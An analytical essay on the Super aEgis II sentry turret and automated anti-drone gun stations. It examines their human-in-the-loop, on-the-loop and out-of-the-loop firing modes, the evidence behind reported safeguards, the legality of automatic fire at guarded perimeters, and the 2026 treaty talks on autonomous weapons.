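The lack of reported shootings is weak evidence that none happened, because air bases are closed to journalists and a shooting at one could easily stay secret. Human operators have reportedly shot dozens of people with Israel's Sentry Tech, which guards a border under far closer public scrutiny. The first reported killing was in December 2008.

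## The reported request for safeguards and the three firing modes

According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, DoDAAM originally meant the Super aEgis II to carry out every step of an engagement by itself, and gave it a speech interface to question and warn the people it detected. Prospective users reportedly worried that it might make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DoDAAM revised the turret to offer three firing modes.

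In the human-in-the-loop mode, the operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a manual command before it can shoot. The other two modes let the gun fire by itself, one with a human supervising and one without. According to DoDAAM, all users at the time had set their turrets to the human-in-the-loop mode.

A product manual could confirm that the three modes exist, but only the people involved in the sales talks know why DoDAAM added them.

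### One intruder in each mode

Suppose a car breaks down at night near an air base in the Gulf, and the driver walks towards the lights. About 2 km out, the turret's thermal sensor picks up a warm, moving shape. The software tracks it, the mount turns the gun towards it and the laser measures the distance. Alarm lights come on in the control room, where a screen shows the picture. Up to this point, the turret can behave the same way in all three modes.

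A spoken warning can follow, from the turret's speech interface or an operator with a microphone. It gives people who are there by mistake a chance to leave, but only if they hear it in time. Sound takes about six seconds to travel 2 km and a 12.7 mm bullet about four, so a gun that fired one second after the warning began would hit the driver before the first word arrived. The driver must also hear the words over the wind, understand the language and react in a way that looks harmless. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the interface can "interrogate" people, but do not explain how the turret would pick up an answer from far away or what its software would do with one.

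With a human in the loop, the gun does not fire until the operator enters the password and gives the firing command. At first the operator sees only a small figure on the thermal image and cannot tell who it is. By a rough estimate from the Johnson criteria, the operator would have an even chance of identifying a person at about 340 metres at night. The driver needs some 20 minutes to walk that close, which leaves time to repeat the warning or send out a patrol. If the operator has fallen asleep, the driver can reach the fence unharmed, but so can a saboteur.

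The password protects against unauthorised use, for example by a bored conscript or an intruder in the control room. It does not check the target, so an authorised operator can still unlock the gun and shoot the driver. Its value as a safeguard also depends on how often the operator has to enter it, which Boulanin and Verbruggen do not specify. Entering it before every shot would force a short pause, while entering it only at the start of each shift would leave the gun unlocked for hours, during which the operator could fire it by accident.

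Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that on 28 January 2023 a South Korean soldier near the border accidentally fired four rounds from a KR-6, a remotely operated version of the K6 machine gun. It is not known whether that gun had a password lock.

The required approval can catch a wrong target if the operator can see enough and actually makes a judgement. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, point out how little an approval might involve. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which seeks a ban on autonomous weapons. A US Defense Department directive relied on a human operator to "select" the target, but did not make clear what that meant in practice. The operator might have to move a cursor onto the target's image, or might only have to say "Go" if the software had found a single candidate.

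Gubrud and Altmann suggest requiring a deliberate action to open fire and, if there is any doubt about which target is meant, a separate one to choose it first. They would also require the commander to hold fire unless there is enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the software's assessment. DoDAAM's human-in-the-loop mode also requires two actions, but one of them, entering the password, only unlocks the gun. The operator could complete both without choosing between the driver and someone else on the screen.

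Requiring a second person is another possible check. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that each SGR-A1 needed at least an operator and a commander, but they mention no such requirement for the Super aEgis II.

With a human on the loop, the gun fires at the driver unless the operator stops it. No known source gives the delay between the alarm and the shot. The mount can turn to face the opposite way within three seconds, so without a built-in delay the operator might have only a few seconds to notice the alarm, interpret the picture and press the stop control. A longer delay would put the defenders at little disadvantage, because the driver walks only about 40 metres in 30 seconds.

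Even a long delay is useless if the operator is busy elsewhere. Suppose two people approach different turrets at the same moment. An operator who must approve each shot can deal with the alarms one at a time, but if the operator only has a veto, the second gun may fire while the operator is still studying the picture from the first.

With a human out of the loop, nobody studies either picture. An officer may have some control by switching the gun on at dusk and off at dawn, but nobody considers this driver individually. In effect, the officer decided hours earlier to treat anyone who entered the zone after dark as a target. The spoken warning is then the driver's last protection. Stopping with raised hands might not help, since only the SGR-A1 reportedly recognised that gesture.

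The table shows how the three modes would handle some common problems, based on the modes' definitions rather than any published test of the turret.

| Problem | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop | Human-out-of-the-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator misses the alarm | No shot | The gun fires | Nobody is watching, and the gun fires |
| The operator recognises a harmless person | No shot | No shot if the operator stops the gun in time | Nobody is watching, and the gun fires |
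| The operator mistakes a harmless person for an attacker | The gun fires after approval | The gun fires | Nobody is watching, and the gun fires |
| The link to the control room fails | No shot | Depends on how the maker programmed the gun | The gun can still fire |

A broken link is the hardest problem for a gun that needs an operator's approval to fire, because a saboteur can disarm it by cutting the cable unless it has a wireless backup. If the operator has only a veto, the maker has to decide whether the gun shuts down when the link breaks or keeps firing with nobody able to stop it. Israel's Trophy, which shoots down missiles aimed at a vehicle, apparently shuts itself off when it is mounted on an unmanned vehicle and loses contact with its operator. Boulanin and Verbruggen do not say what the Super aEgis II does when it loses contact.

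### The evidence for the request

Boulanin and Verbruggen's only source for the account is Simon Parkin's BBC article of 16 July 2015. They used DoDAAM's product page only for the turret's sensors and movement. Their study also drew on background interviews with experts, but they cite none here. The SIPRI survey therefore does not independently confirm Parkin's account.

The paper says that users "reportedly" expressed concern, and it attributes the statement about current settings to DoDAAM, but it states without qualification that DoDAAM revised the turret because of that concern. All three claims come from the same article, so the claim about the revision is no better supported than the other two.

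The account probably came from DoDAAM. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, and a coalition of campaign groups wanted a ban, so a company selling such a gun would benefit from reports that every customer kept a human in charge. But the account also includes the unflattering detail that potential buyers did not trust the product. A company inventing the story would more likely have given itself the credit for the safeguards. This makes it more plausible that there was a real request, but does not confirm its details.

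DoDAAM was in a good position to know what potential buyers asked for, since the requests would have come to it, but it was less able to know how customers used the turret afterwards. Its engineers could see the mode at delivery and perhaps during maintenance, but a customer could change it between visits without telling them. The survey also uses the word "current" in November 2017 for information about users that dates from July 2015 at the latest.

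Asian Scientist Magazine's *Hello, World! Meet 10 Made-In-Asia Robots* (2017) offers only weak support for the account. This short item reports that DoDAAM's engineers added a password to calm fears that the machine would engage without warning, but it does not attribute those fears to customers and gives no source. It came out a year and a half after the BBC article and may repeat it. It also claims that the turret uses a fish-eye camera and satellite data to find its target, neither of which is in the catalogue specifications.

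It is also uncertain who made the request. Boulanin and Verbruggen call them "prospective users" and name no country. Some were probably from the Middle East, because DoDAAM's only known foreign customers are the UAE and Qatar. But South Korea's armed forces were also an obvious prospective user, since the gun was developed with the Korean border in mind. Some prospective users may never have bought the turret. The request is therefore evidence of what potential buyers wanted, but only probably of what export customers wanted.

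### The manual mode of 2010

Earlier reports cast some doubt on the idea that DoDAAM built a fully automatic gun and added human control later. On 7 December 2010, weeks after the turret's public showing, New Atlas wrote that it could run in a fully autonomous mode or in a manual mode "for more human intervention". In April 2011, StrategyPage (2011) wrote that human operators monitored the turrets and controlled whether the guns could fire. This second report is weaker evidence about the Super aEgis II because it described towers on the Korean border that may have carried other guns.

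In October 2012, Gizmodo's *South Korea’s Auto-Turret Can Kill a Man in the Dead of Night* again described two modes, one in which the turret targeted, tracked and fired without human help, and a "slave mode" in which a remote operator aimed and fired. The article also quoted DoDAAM's vice-president, Park Sung-ho, who had told Reuters that robots for "guarding and monitoring" could replace soldiers and reduce losses. Park does not mention automatic fire in the article, and a gun that needs approval to fire would still save manpower if one operator oversaw several guns.

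Cleary's video report can be read either way. It describes the turret as needing "no human presence" but also as operated from a distant control room. "No human presence" probably means that nobody has to stand beside the gun.

The undated catalogue entries are consistent with these reports. For the Super aEgis II, Army Guide lists manual and autonomous firing "with Safety", as well as "Stand Alone and Slave Mode Operation". The entries for the original aEgis and the Super aEgis I also list manual and autonomous firing, and describe guns that fire remotely on demand. The entry for the aEgis II mentions a "Dual Safety" without explaining it. The first aEgis already had its semi-automatic setting in about 2007, so the company probably still had this idea in mind in 2010.

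However, a manual mode may differ from the human-in-the-loop mode in the SIPRI survey. In the manual mode Gizmodo describes, the operator both aims and fires the gun, as with an ordinary remote weapon station. With a human in the loop, the software can find and follow the driver and aim the gun, and the operator only has to unlock it and approve the shot. With just the two modes of 2010, buyers might have had to choose between doing almost everything themselves and leaving everything to the software, so a mode in between would have been a real improvement.

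Army Guide's catalogue entry for the Super aEgis II lists "Simple Switching to Manual Operation Mode on Emergency" as a feature. The wording suggests that automatic operation is normal and manual control is a fallback, which fits the idea that DoDAAM started from automation. But the line may refer only to scanning and tracking, not to firing.

### What DoDAAM may have changed

The earlier reports and the SIPRI account are compatible if DoDAAM strengthened controls that the turret already had. The 2010 turret would then have had a manual and an automatic mode, and the company would have added the password, and perhaps the in-between mode, after hearing buyers' concerns. This reading is the most likely because it fits both the older aEgis and the press reports. It implies that "original design" refers to what the turret could do by itself, not to a gun without any human control. It also implies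 that buyers' concerns led to smaller changes than the story first suggests.

Alternatively, the request may have come before the public saw the turret. DoDAAM may have shown potential buyers an automatic prototype in 2010 or earlier, then added manual control in time for the October trade fair. That would fit the words "prospective users" well. But DoDAAM would have had to leave out a control that its smaller gun had offered three years before, and no known source describes such a prototype.

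Alternatively, someone at DoDAAM may have simplified the story for a journalist without meaning to mislead. Arms buyers routinely discuss how a weapon should work, and this person could have summarised several conversations over several years as a single request followed by a single redesign. In that case, buyers may still have asked for safeguards, but the reported order of events would be unreliable.

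Dated manuals from before and after the change would help considerably in deciding between these possibilities. If a manual from 2010 already described a password and an approval for each shot, the redesign could hardly have happened after the turret went on show. A contract specifying the safeguards would be even better evidence, because it would also identify the customer.

### Why a setting is weaker than a missing capability

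DoDAAM did not remove automatic fire, whatever else it changed. In 2020, StrategyPage wrote that the turret had numerous features to prevent accidental firing, but that DoDAAM could modify most of them at a customer's request so that the software detected people and fired by itself. It did not name the features or say which were permanent. StrategyPage is unreliable on this turret, but the SIPRI account supports the same conclusion because it includes a human-out-of-the-loop mode, which requires the turret to be able to fire without human approval.

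The two sources differ on who can make the change. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that users configured the turret, which suggests that an army can choose the mode itself. StrategyPage describes a modification on request, which suggests that the customer has to go back to DoDAAM. If DoDAAM has to do the work, it can refuse, and it will at least know that a customer has switched to automatic fire, whereas it may never find out if the customer can switch modes from a menu. It is also unclear whether the password protects the choice of mode. A password that guards only the firing command would be of little use if anyone at the console could select a mode that did not require it.

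This kind of safeguard is hard to rely on. If a weapon can already find, track and prioritise targets and attack them once a human approves, Gubrud and Altmann write, making it fully autonomous "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They consider it virtually impossible to verify that software contains no such option, and expect armed forces to reject such checks as too intrusive. Altmann (2024) adds in *Verification Is Possible* that even a successful inspection would prove little, because the owner could upload a different version soon afterwards.

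Official labels do not solve this problem. Gubrud (2015) notes that, under the US directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may have every technical capability of an autonomous one except target selection. By that definition, a Super aEgis II could count as semi-autonomous when set to require approval and as autonomous after a change of mode.

A missing capability is a stronger safeguard because someone has to build it before anyone can use it. If the gun's firing circuit ran through a switch in the control room that only a human hand could close, no change to the software could fire the gun. An army could still rewire it, but that would take time, parts and a technician, and an inspector could look for the new wiring. A gun that lacks only the software for automatic fire has an intermediate level of protection, because its owner would need a new program and would have to test it before trusting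 it near its own soldiers.

Testing is the main practical obstacle in Gubrud and Altmann's argument, because they expect militarily powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive trials in autonomous mode, which would be hard to hide. This obstacle is smaller for a customer who wants automatic fire from the Super aEgis II. The turret is a single gun on a fixed mount, and StrategyPage reports that DoDAAM and the South Korean military have already tested it extensively in autonomous mode.

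The setting still matters because on an ordinary night it determines whether the lost driver lives, and a customer can also use it to make a turret more restrictive. But the mode an army uses in peacetime is a poor predictor of the mode it would use during an attack, when its operators might be overwhelmed or its control room damaged. Automatic fire would be most tempting then, and switching to it might take only minutes.

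Gubrud and Altmann propose sealed records of every attack, which would let outsiders check how an army had used the gun, even if they could not check what it was able to do. For the driver at the fence, the control room would save the picture that the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. A computer would calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record but cannot be used to reconstruct it. A tamper-resistant device would store the code with the time of the command and send a copy to a similar device on the gun, which would record the time of the shot.

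The army would keep the recordings, and an international body would periodically collect only the codes. If someone later suspected the gun had fired by itself, the body could ask for the recording and calculate its code again. A match would show that nobody had edited the file, and the recorded times would show whether the command came before the shot. Altmann thinks the cost would be negligible and political will is the main difficulty. The method could prove that a human gave the command, but not that the human had looked carefully at the driver first.

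DoDAAM's control station already includes a video recorder, so its customers may have part of such a record. There are no known reports of customers sealing their recordings or showing them to outsiders.

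## Whether automatic fire at a guarded perimeter would be lawful

In a 2015 BBC article, DoDAAM said that all its customers required a human to approve each shot, but its engineers described human intervention as "a temporary state" and aimed to make the gun more automatic. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm 2017), a legal study for the Geneva Academy, cites the engineers' remarks. A customer that stopped requiring human approval would need to know whether a gun may lawfully fire by itself at people who approach a fence.

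No treaty specifically bans or limits autonomy in weapons, so whether automatic fire at a guarded perimeter is lawful depends on two older bodies of law. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, govern fighting between the parties to an armed conflict. Human rights law governs how a state treats people in general, and it still applies in wartime except where the laws of war displace it.

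Some lawyers and campaigners argue that a gun that cannot tell a civilian from a fighter, or judge whether force is proportionate, may never lawfully fire by itself. Others would allow automatic fire in places where nobody can reasonably expect civilians.

### The argument for a complete ban

In war, an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objects, and must call off an attack if the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Brehm (2019), in *Targeting people*, a policy note for the British campaign group Article 36, lists further duties. Attackers must spare anyone who is out of the fight because of capture, wounds, sickness or unconsciousness, or who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender. They must also do everything feasible to verify that the law does not protect their target.

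Supporters of a ban also claim that software cannot make these judgements. The Super aEgis II cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because no sensor measures the military value of stopping one intruder or weighs it against the danger to a herder standing behind him. Human Rights Watch concludes that autonomous weapons would kill arbitrarily and so violate the right to life, and it expects them to have similar difficulty following the rules for war and for peacetime.

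The best reply to the objection that a sentry gun cannot recognise civilians is that the law binds the people who use a weapon, not the weapon itself. A rifle bullet cannot recognise a civilian either, and the soldier who fires it complies with the law by choosing when and where to shoot. A commander could comply by switching on a sentry gun only where every possible target is lawful. The objection may also weaken as software gets better at recognising civilians.

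Some opponents therefore rely on arguments that would still hold if the software improved. Heyns (2017), a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argues that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy in the use of force. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war more closely than humans do. A soldier who may lawfully shoot a frightened enemy conscript can still decide not to, while a gun in automatic mode fires whenever its conditions are met. But many governments do not accept that existing law bans autonomous weapons.

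### The argument from an empty zone

Supporters of automatic fire base their argument on the gun's location rather than its software. In war, soldiers may shoot enemy combatants because of their status, even when they pose no immediate threat. Supporters argue that if a zone is closed so well that only combatants can enter, a gun that fires at every warm, moving shape will hit only lawful targets. With no civilians nearby, there is also no civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage.

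Their usual example is the DMZ. Brehm quotes a 2015 essay by Velez-Green that called it "so heavily fortified that there are no civilians in it", and a Samsung engineer, Myung Ho Yoo, who said in 2007, "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy."

However, people do cross the line for other reasons. Brehm mentions a North Korean soldier who walked across the DMZ in 2015 to defect, and a South Korean civilian, wanted for assault, who was reported in 2009 to have crossed it. Brehm calls such crossings rare, but the proportion of entrants who are harmless matters more than their number, and in a zone that hardly anyone enters, a few defectors could be the majority. Velez-Green advised against automatic guns on borders where the vast majority of those who cross are not military threats. If StrategyPage is right that most people detected in the DMZ are North Koreans trying to escape,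 that advice would apply there.

A civilian who defects keeps a civilian's protection throughout. An enemy soldier who creeps towards the fence in the dark without any sign of surrender remains a lawful target in wartime, even if he intends to defect. He gains protection once he clearly shows that he is surrendering, but the gun would probably not detect that.

Velez-Green considers such a gun acceptable if it does not do "more harm than good" overall, even though the first non-combatants it engaged might die because the operator could not foresee the mistake in time to stop it. The laws of war tolerate some wrongful deaths, including those of people whom attackers misidentify, but the attackers must first take precautions. The Super aEgis II already has a camera, a loudspeaker and a mode in which an operator approves each shot, so a human check is normally feasible. An army that switched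 this mode off would struggle to show that it had done everything feasible to verify its targets. It would have a better case if the link to the control room had failed or if too many attackers came at once.

### When the attack begins

How closely a human must supervise the gun in war also depends on what counts as one attack, because the duties to verify targets and weigh civilian harm apply to each attack. The 1977 treaty that sets out these duties defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Its drafters reportedly agreed that an attack occurs whenever a landmine directly endangers a person.

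If the same approach applies to a sentry gun, every person it selects is the target of a separate attack, and someone must apply the rules to each of them. Brehm notes that this would leave little or no room for automatic fire. Alternatively, a single attack could begin when an officer switches the gun on and cover everyone who enters its range until it is switched off. The officer would then apply the rules once, without knowing who will come or how many. Fire that would have been lawful when the officer switched the gun on at dusk might be unlawful by midnight if a ceasefire had begun or villagers had fled towards the fence.

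Legal scholars differ on how to handle such changes. Lieblich and Benvenisti, whom Brehm cites, consider it unlawful to leave the final decision to algorithms that nobody can alter in real time. Margulies would allow the weapon to engage targets without a human approving each one, but would limit how long and how widely it operates independently and have soldiers check and adjust it often. He might accept the human-on-the-loop mode if the operator paid attention and had time to intervene. None of these scholars would accept the human-out-of-the-loop mode for more than a short period.

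Brehm concludes that humans must exercise continuous control over each attack, or at least check it at frequent intervals, and must limit its area and duration. This allows some automatic fire in wartime. An army could more easily justify such fire against an object shaped like an enemy tank than against a human shape, because a tank is military by nature, while a person may be a civilian or may have stopped fighting.

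### An air base at peace

The empty-zone argument depends on the laws of war applying. The British rights group Privacy International (2026) complains that debate about autonomous weapons often focuses too narrowly on armed conflict. This matters for sentry guns because most fences stand in places where nobody is fighting.

Brehm treats the rules of law enforcement as the default. A gun that a state installs to guard a border in peacetime cannot start a war by accident, because no official has decided to fight one. Even during a war, a shot falls under the wartime rules only if humans intend it to help one side against the other. When the UAE sent forces to Yemen in 2015, for example, a thief at the fence of one of its bases did not become an enemy combatant. Brehm also doubts that the wartime rules automatically govern a border between states that are technically still at war, as the two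 Koreas are. If that is right, those rules may not apply even at the Korean border, the favourite example for automatic fire.

Under human rights law, an official may use lethal force only as a last resort, and only against someone they reasonably believe poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury. This applies even if the person will otherwise escape. Brehm draws mainly on three groups of cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

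The first concerned East Germany, which secured its border with mines. These included fragmentation mines on the fence, set off by a trip wire, which the public took for automatic guns. The former head of the border troops argued before a UN committee that the mines were in military exclusion zones behind high fences and warning signs, and that nobody had deployed them with intent to kill. The European court rejected similar arguments from former East German leaders in 2001. It objected to the weapons' automatic and indiscriminate effect and to the border guards' orders to protect the border at all costs. An air base differs in one important way, because East Germany was stopping almost its whole population from leaving.

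A Turkish case is closer to the situation at an air base. Security forces had laid mines around their station, and a boy named Erkan Erol lost a leg when he followed his sheep into the minefield. In 2006 the court accepted that the mines were there to protect the security forces and that the state had not deliberately endangered the boy. There was a fence with warning signs, and the villagers knew of the danger. The court still found a violation of the right to life because it considered these measures clearly insufficient on land where the village grazed its animals. Brehm infers that a state with such a weapon must effectively keep out everyone whom it might hit but may not lawfully kill. The judgment is weaker as a precedent because the court relied on a treaty that did not yet exist when the accident happened.

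The remaining cases arose from shootings along the ceasefire line in Cyprus. The court held that soldiers must assess in each case whether lethal force is absolutely necessary, even if the person has ignored a warning, may be carrying a weapon or is wearing the other side's uniform. Under that standard, a warning from the turret's loudspeaker would not be enough to make shooting a trespasser lawful, nor would a match by the uniform-recognition software that DoDAAM was reportedly developing.

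None of these judgments binds South Korea, Qatar or the UAE, which are outside the European court's jurisdiction. They are persuasive because the ban on arbitrary killing also applies outside Europe, but a Gulf court need not apply them in the same way.

Brehm lists airfields among the places where preventing unauthorised access could hardly justify an automatic killing zone. A remote gun also weakens the usual justification for shooting, because it removes the guards from danger at the fence. People elsewhere on the base may still be in danger, but someone has to judge whether they are. Brehm would require a human to be personally and actively engaged throughout any use of force outside combat. This requirement rules out the human-out-of-the-loop mode at a peacetime air base, and probably the human-on-the-loop mode too, because an operator who merely fails to press a stop button has not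 decided that the shot is necessary.

Brehm allows for one narrow exception, which Heyns had proposed. Police might let a machine choose the moment to shoot a particular hostage-taker who appears for only a split second, while humans supervise the machine constantly. In that case, humans have already chosen the person and established the threat, which they have not done for an unknown figure at a fence.

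A less deadly weapon would give the operator more options, but it would still need human control because it can injure or kill. At a US Air Force display in 2004, a robot called Scout confronted an intruder who was trying to reach the aircraft. It used pepper spray only after he refused to obey its controller's commands.

### An attacker, a lost worker and a person with raised hands

If an enemy soldier with a rocket launcher walks towards an air base in wartime, the defenders may shoot him on sight, so a complete ban on automatic fire hinders them most in this case. The hindrance is small against one man on foot but would grow if thirty attackers came together. In a properly closed zone, an automatic first burst could be lawful. If it leaves him too badly wounded to fight, the law protects him from then on. He is still warm and may still be moving, so the gun could keep firing at him unless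 its program or an operator stopped it.

In peacetime, guards may kill an attacker who is about to fire if nothing less would stop him. The guard's belief that this is the case makes the shot lawful. A gun in automatic mode might shoot at the same moment, but nobody would have formed that belief, and the gun would also have shot a man carrying a length of pipe.

A lost worker is a civilian, and nobody argues that a guard may knowingly shoot one. A complete ban would require an operator to look at the worker before any shot. The empty-zone argument relies on the fence and signs to keep the worker out, which Erol's case shows can be difficult. In war, shooting the worker by reasonable mistake would not necessarily be unlawful. But a commander who knew that repair crews used the road beside the fence could not reasonably expect the zone to be free of civilians, so the empty-zone argument would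 fail before the gun fired. In peacetime, the shot would be unlawful even if the worker had ignored the loudspeaker.

A person with raised hands is the hardest case for supporters of the empty zone. Excluding civilians does not solve the problem, because soldiers would be expected to surrender in a zone that only they enter. In war, a person whose raised hands clearly signal surrender is protected. In peacetime, guards should arrest the person unless there is still a threat to life. Samsung reportedly taught its software to recognise the gesture, which would save some people but not a wounded soldier who cannot lift his arms. Brehm cites Sparrow's argument that signs of surrender depend on context and that recognising them requires interpreting human intentions.

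Human approval does not solve the problem of recognizing surrender at long range. At the limit of the turret's night range, a person is probably too small on the thermal image for an operator to see raised arms. The operator could enter the password and fire without any chance of seeing a surrender. At most perimeters, it would be feasible to hold fire until the person came closer.

### The treaty talks in late 2026

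Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would cover automatic fire from the Super aEgis II in war. In June 2026 the ICRC called for talks on a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons in armed conflict (*A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, 2026). On 4 September, according to a UN (2026) transcript, an expert group under the convention adopted by consensus a final report that includes elements of a possible agreement. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Read literally, this could cover the Korean turret even when a customer has set it to require approval.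 Turkey's view, according to another UN transcript, is that the final text creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, although seven had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both disappeared from the text. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any member can also block the next step. Even a binding protocol would not protect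 a trespasser at a peacetime air base, because the convention does not cover law enforcement.

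## Gun stations against drones and who approves their fire

Most legal objections to automatic fire at a fence are about firing at people. Gulf buyers now want automated guns mainly to shoot at drones, which can arrive in groups and leave an operator only seconds to decide whether to fire.

Iran began large-scale strikes on the UAE on 28 February 2026. By 5 March the UAE's defence ministry had counted 1,072 drones, nearly 180 a day, according to the Emirati newspaper Aletihad (2026). Air defences intercepted 1,001 of them, and 71 fell inside the country. The pace then slowed. Virgin Radio Dubai's *UAE air defences intercept 10 missiles, 50 drones on Sunday* (2026) gave the ministry's count of intercepted drones as 2,191 by 5 April. By then the attacks had killed 13 people and wounded 217.

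Missiles are an expensive way to stop drone attacks. An Iranian Shahed attack drone can cost around $35,000, while some interceptor missiles cost about $4 million, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026). Gun ammunition is far cheaper, but a gun protects only the area around it, so it is usually the last layer of defence after jammers and missiles.

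### Orders from the Gulf

The Australian company Electro Optic Systems (EOS) makes Slinger, a remote weapon station with a 30 mm cannon and a radar for tracking drones. Two weeks after the strikes began, EOS's *Counter-Drone Orders (US$45M)* (2026) announced a US$42 million Slinger order from a defence contractor in an unnamed Middle Eastern country.

On 19 June, Generation 5, a UAE-owned defence supplier in Abu Dhabi, placed a larger order for Slingers, worth US$124 million (about A$175 million), according to EOS's *New Counter Drone Order (US$124m) and Middle East JV for Laser Weapons* (2026). The price includes cannons, spares and training, but EOS did not disclose the number of stations. It expects to deliver them in 2027 and 2028 if it obtains export approvals. The two companies also agreed, subject to conditions, to set up a joint venture that would build other EOS gun stations in the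 UAE. By 30 June, EOS had A$846 million of orders on its books, 84 per cent more than six months earlier (EOS (2026)).

The UAE was interested in such weapons before the war. In November 2025 the Emirati company Calidus showed Damita, a set of anti-drone weapons, at the Dubai Airshow. *Dubai Airshow 2025* (Binnie, 2025) lists a 35 mm gun turret on an armoured vehicle, a second vehicle with an EOS gun station, a laser, and equipment that stops drones without shooting them down. The 35 mm turret comes from the German company Rheinmetall. NiDAR, a program by the European company MARSS, combines the sensor data and coordinates the weapons. EOS, which makes Slinger, bought MARSS in June 2026 and now owns Damita's control software.

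### What ten seconds cost

A person walking at 1.4 metres per second needs about 24 minutes to cover the last 2 km to a gun. A Shahed flies at less than 200 km/h, according to the Kyiv Post. At 51 metres per second (about 184 km/h), it crosses 1.5 km in 29 seconds. If an operator needs ten seconds to study the picture and approve a shot, that takes up about a third of the drone's crossing time.

| | Person on foot | Drone |
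|---|---|---|
| Distance at first detection | 2,000 m | 1,500 m |
| Time to reach the gun | About 24 minutes | About 29 seconds |
| Distance covered during the approval | 14 m | 510 m |
| Share of the available time | 0.7 per cent | 34 per cent |

The operator could spend a full minute assessing the person and barely weaken the defence. Even against a single drone, the ten seconds needed for approval may not delay the shot. If the gun has an effective range of 800 metres, a drone first seen at 1,500 metres takes almost 14 seconds to come within range, so an operator who starts at once can approve the shot before then.

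The difficulty starts when several drones arrive together. If three appear at 1,500 metres and the operator takes them one at a time, the approvals come at these points:

| Drone | Approval | Distance from the gun | Time left to hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | After 10 seconds | 990 m | 19 seconds, the last 16 within range |
| Second | After 20 seconds | 480 m | 9 seconds |
| Third | After 30 seconds | It has already arrived | None |

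Turning the gun, firing and checking for a hit also take time, so the second drone might get through as well. Three people approaching on foot would have walked only 42 metres by the third approval.

Earlier warning would help. A radar that detected the drones at 5 km would give the operator 98 seconds, enough for nine approvals, although the ninth drone would be only about 400 metres away by then. But attack drones fly low and use the terrain to hide, Robbie Draper, who directs MARSS's operations in the Middle East, explained in the company's *Countering Iran's uncrewed threats*. By the time ground sensors detect one, the operator has lost much of the time to decide.

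Another solution is for the operator to approve several shots at once, for example by selecting a group of drones on the screen or authorising fire at everything that crosses a certain line in the next two minutes. The second option comes close to automatic fire, because the operator approves shots at drones that have not yet appeared.

A veto also saves time. If the gun waits ten seconds for an objection before each shot, it can run three countdowns at once and fire at all three drones as they come within range. The operator then has ten seconds to judge all three, or little more than three seconds each.

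Emirates7, an Emirati news site, reports that Damita can intercept 20 drones a minute, or one every three seconds. An operator who took ten seconds to approve each interception would limit it to six a minute. MARSS advertises control by a single operator, so at the full rate that person would have to approve each interception within about three seconds, approve several at once or let the software fire without approval.

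### Who approves the shot

| Weapon | What the software does | Who approves fire |
|---|---|---|
| Slinger | Tracks the target and aims | The operator; the maker is developing other modes |
| Damita | Detects, classifies and ranks threats and coordinates the weapons | Not disclosed |
| Bullfrog | Detects, identifies and tracks the target and aims | The operator, according to the maker; one trade report describes only supervision |
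| Sky Sentinel | Detects, tracks, aims and can fire | Possibly nobody |

Slinger's software follows the target, and the operator chooses when to fire. "The system doesn't identify targets, the operator does," EOS told the trade publication Military Vehicle Systems in an undated interview on EOS's website. The company called this human-in-the-loop control "inherent" to the system, but said it was working with AI companies to automate identification.

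Slinger may not always require human approval to fire. In October 2025 EOS's American subsidiary announced that it was developing "selectable levels of autonomy" for the weapon. *U.S. production of upgraded Slinger anti-drone weapon signals new counter-UAS phase*, an article on the trade site Army Recognition, lists human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and "guarded" modes but does not explain "guarded". These options would make Slinger more like the Super aEgis II, which also has three modes. Neither of EOS's announcements of its Middle Eastern orders specifies a firing mode, so it is unknown whether the UAE's stations will include the new options.

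MARSS advertises Damita as offering "autonomous kill-chain management", meaning that software runs the sequence from detecting a threat to destroying it, and "machine-speed" engagement. Its marketing does not explain who gives the order to fire. MARSS's software has worked with human approval before. *MARSS Demonstrates NiDAR C-UAS Solution at Red Sands 2024* (Mackenzie, 2024) describes an exercise in Saudi Arabia in which NiDAR ranked simulated attackers, recommended a response to the operator and passed the target's position to an EOS gun station, all "overseen by a human in the loop".

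Draper's interview, from the second week of the Iranian attacks, also suggests that a human usually decides. He said the aim was to automate the work leading up to a decision so that operators were not "drowning in noise". It was not to remove the human, "not yet, under existing ConOps", meaning the armed forces' current plans for using the equipment. Draper was speaking about air defence in general, so his remark does not show how Calidus or the UAE has set up Damita, but it does suggest that the restriction lies in the users' procedures and could change with them.

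Bullfrog, made by the Texan company Allen Control Systems, is a smaller station that usually carries a 7.62 mm machine gun. Roaten (2026), in *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon*, gives its maximum effective range as 800 metres. A drone flying at 51 metres per second would cross that distance in just under 16 seconds. If the operator took ten seconds to approve fire after the drone came within range, less than six seconds would remain for shooting.

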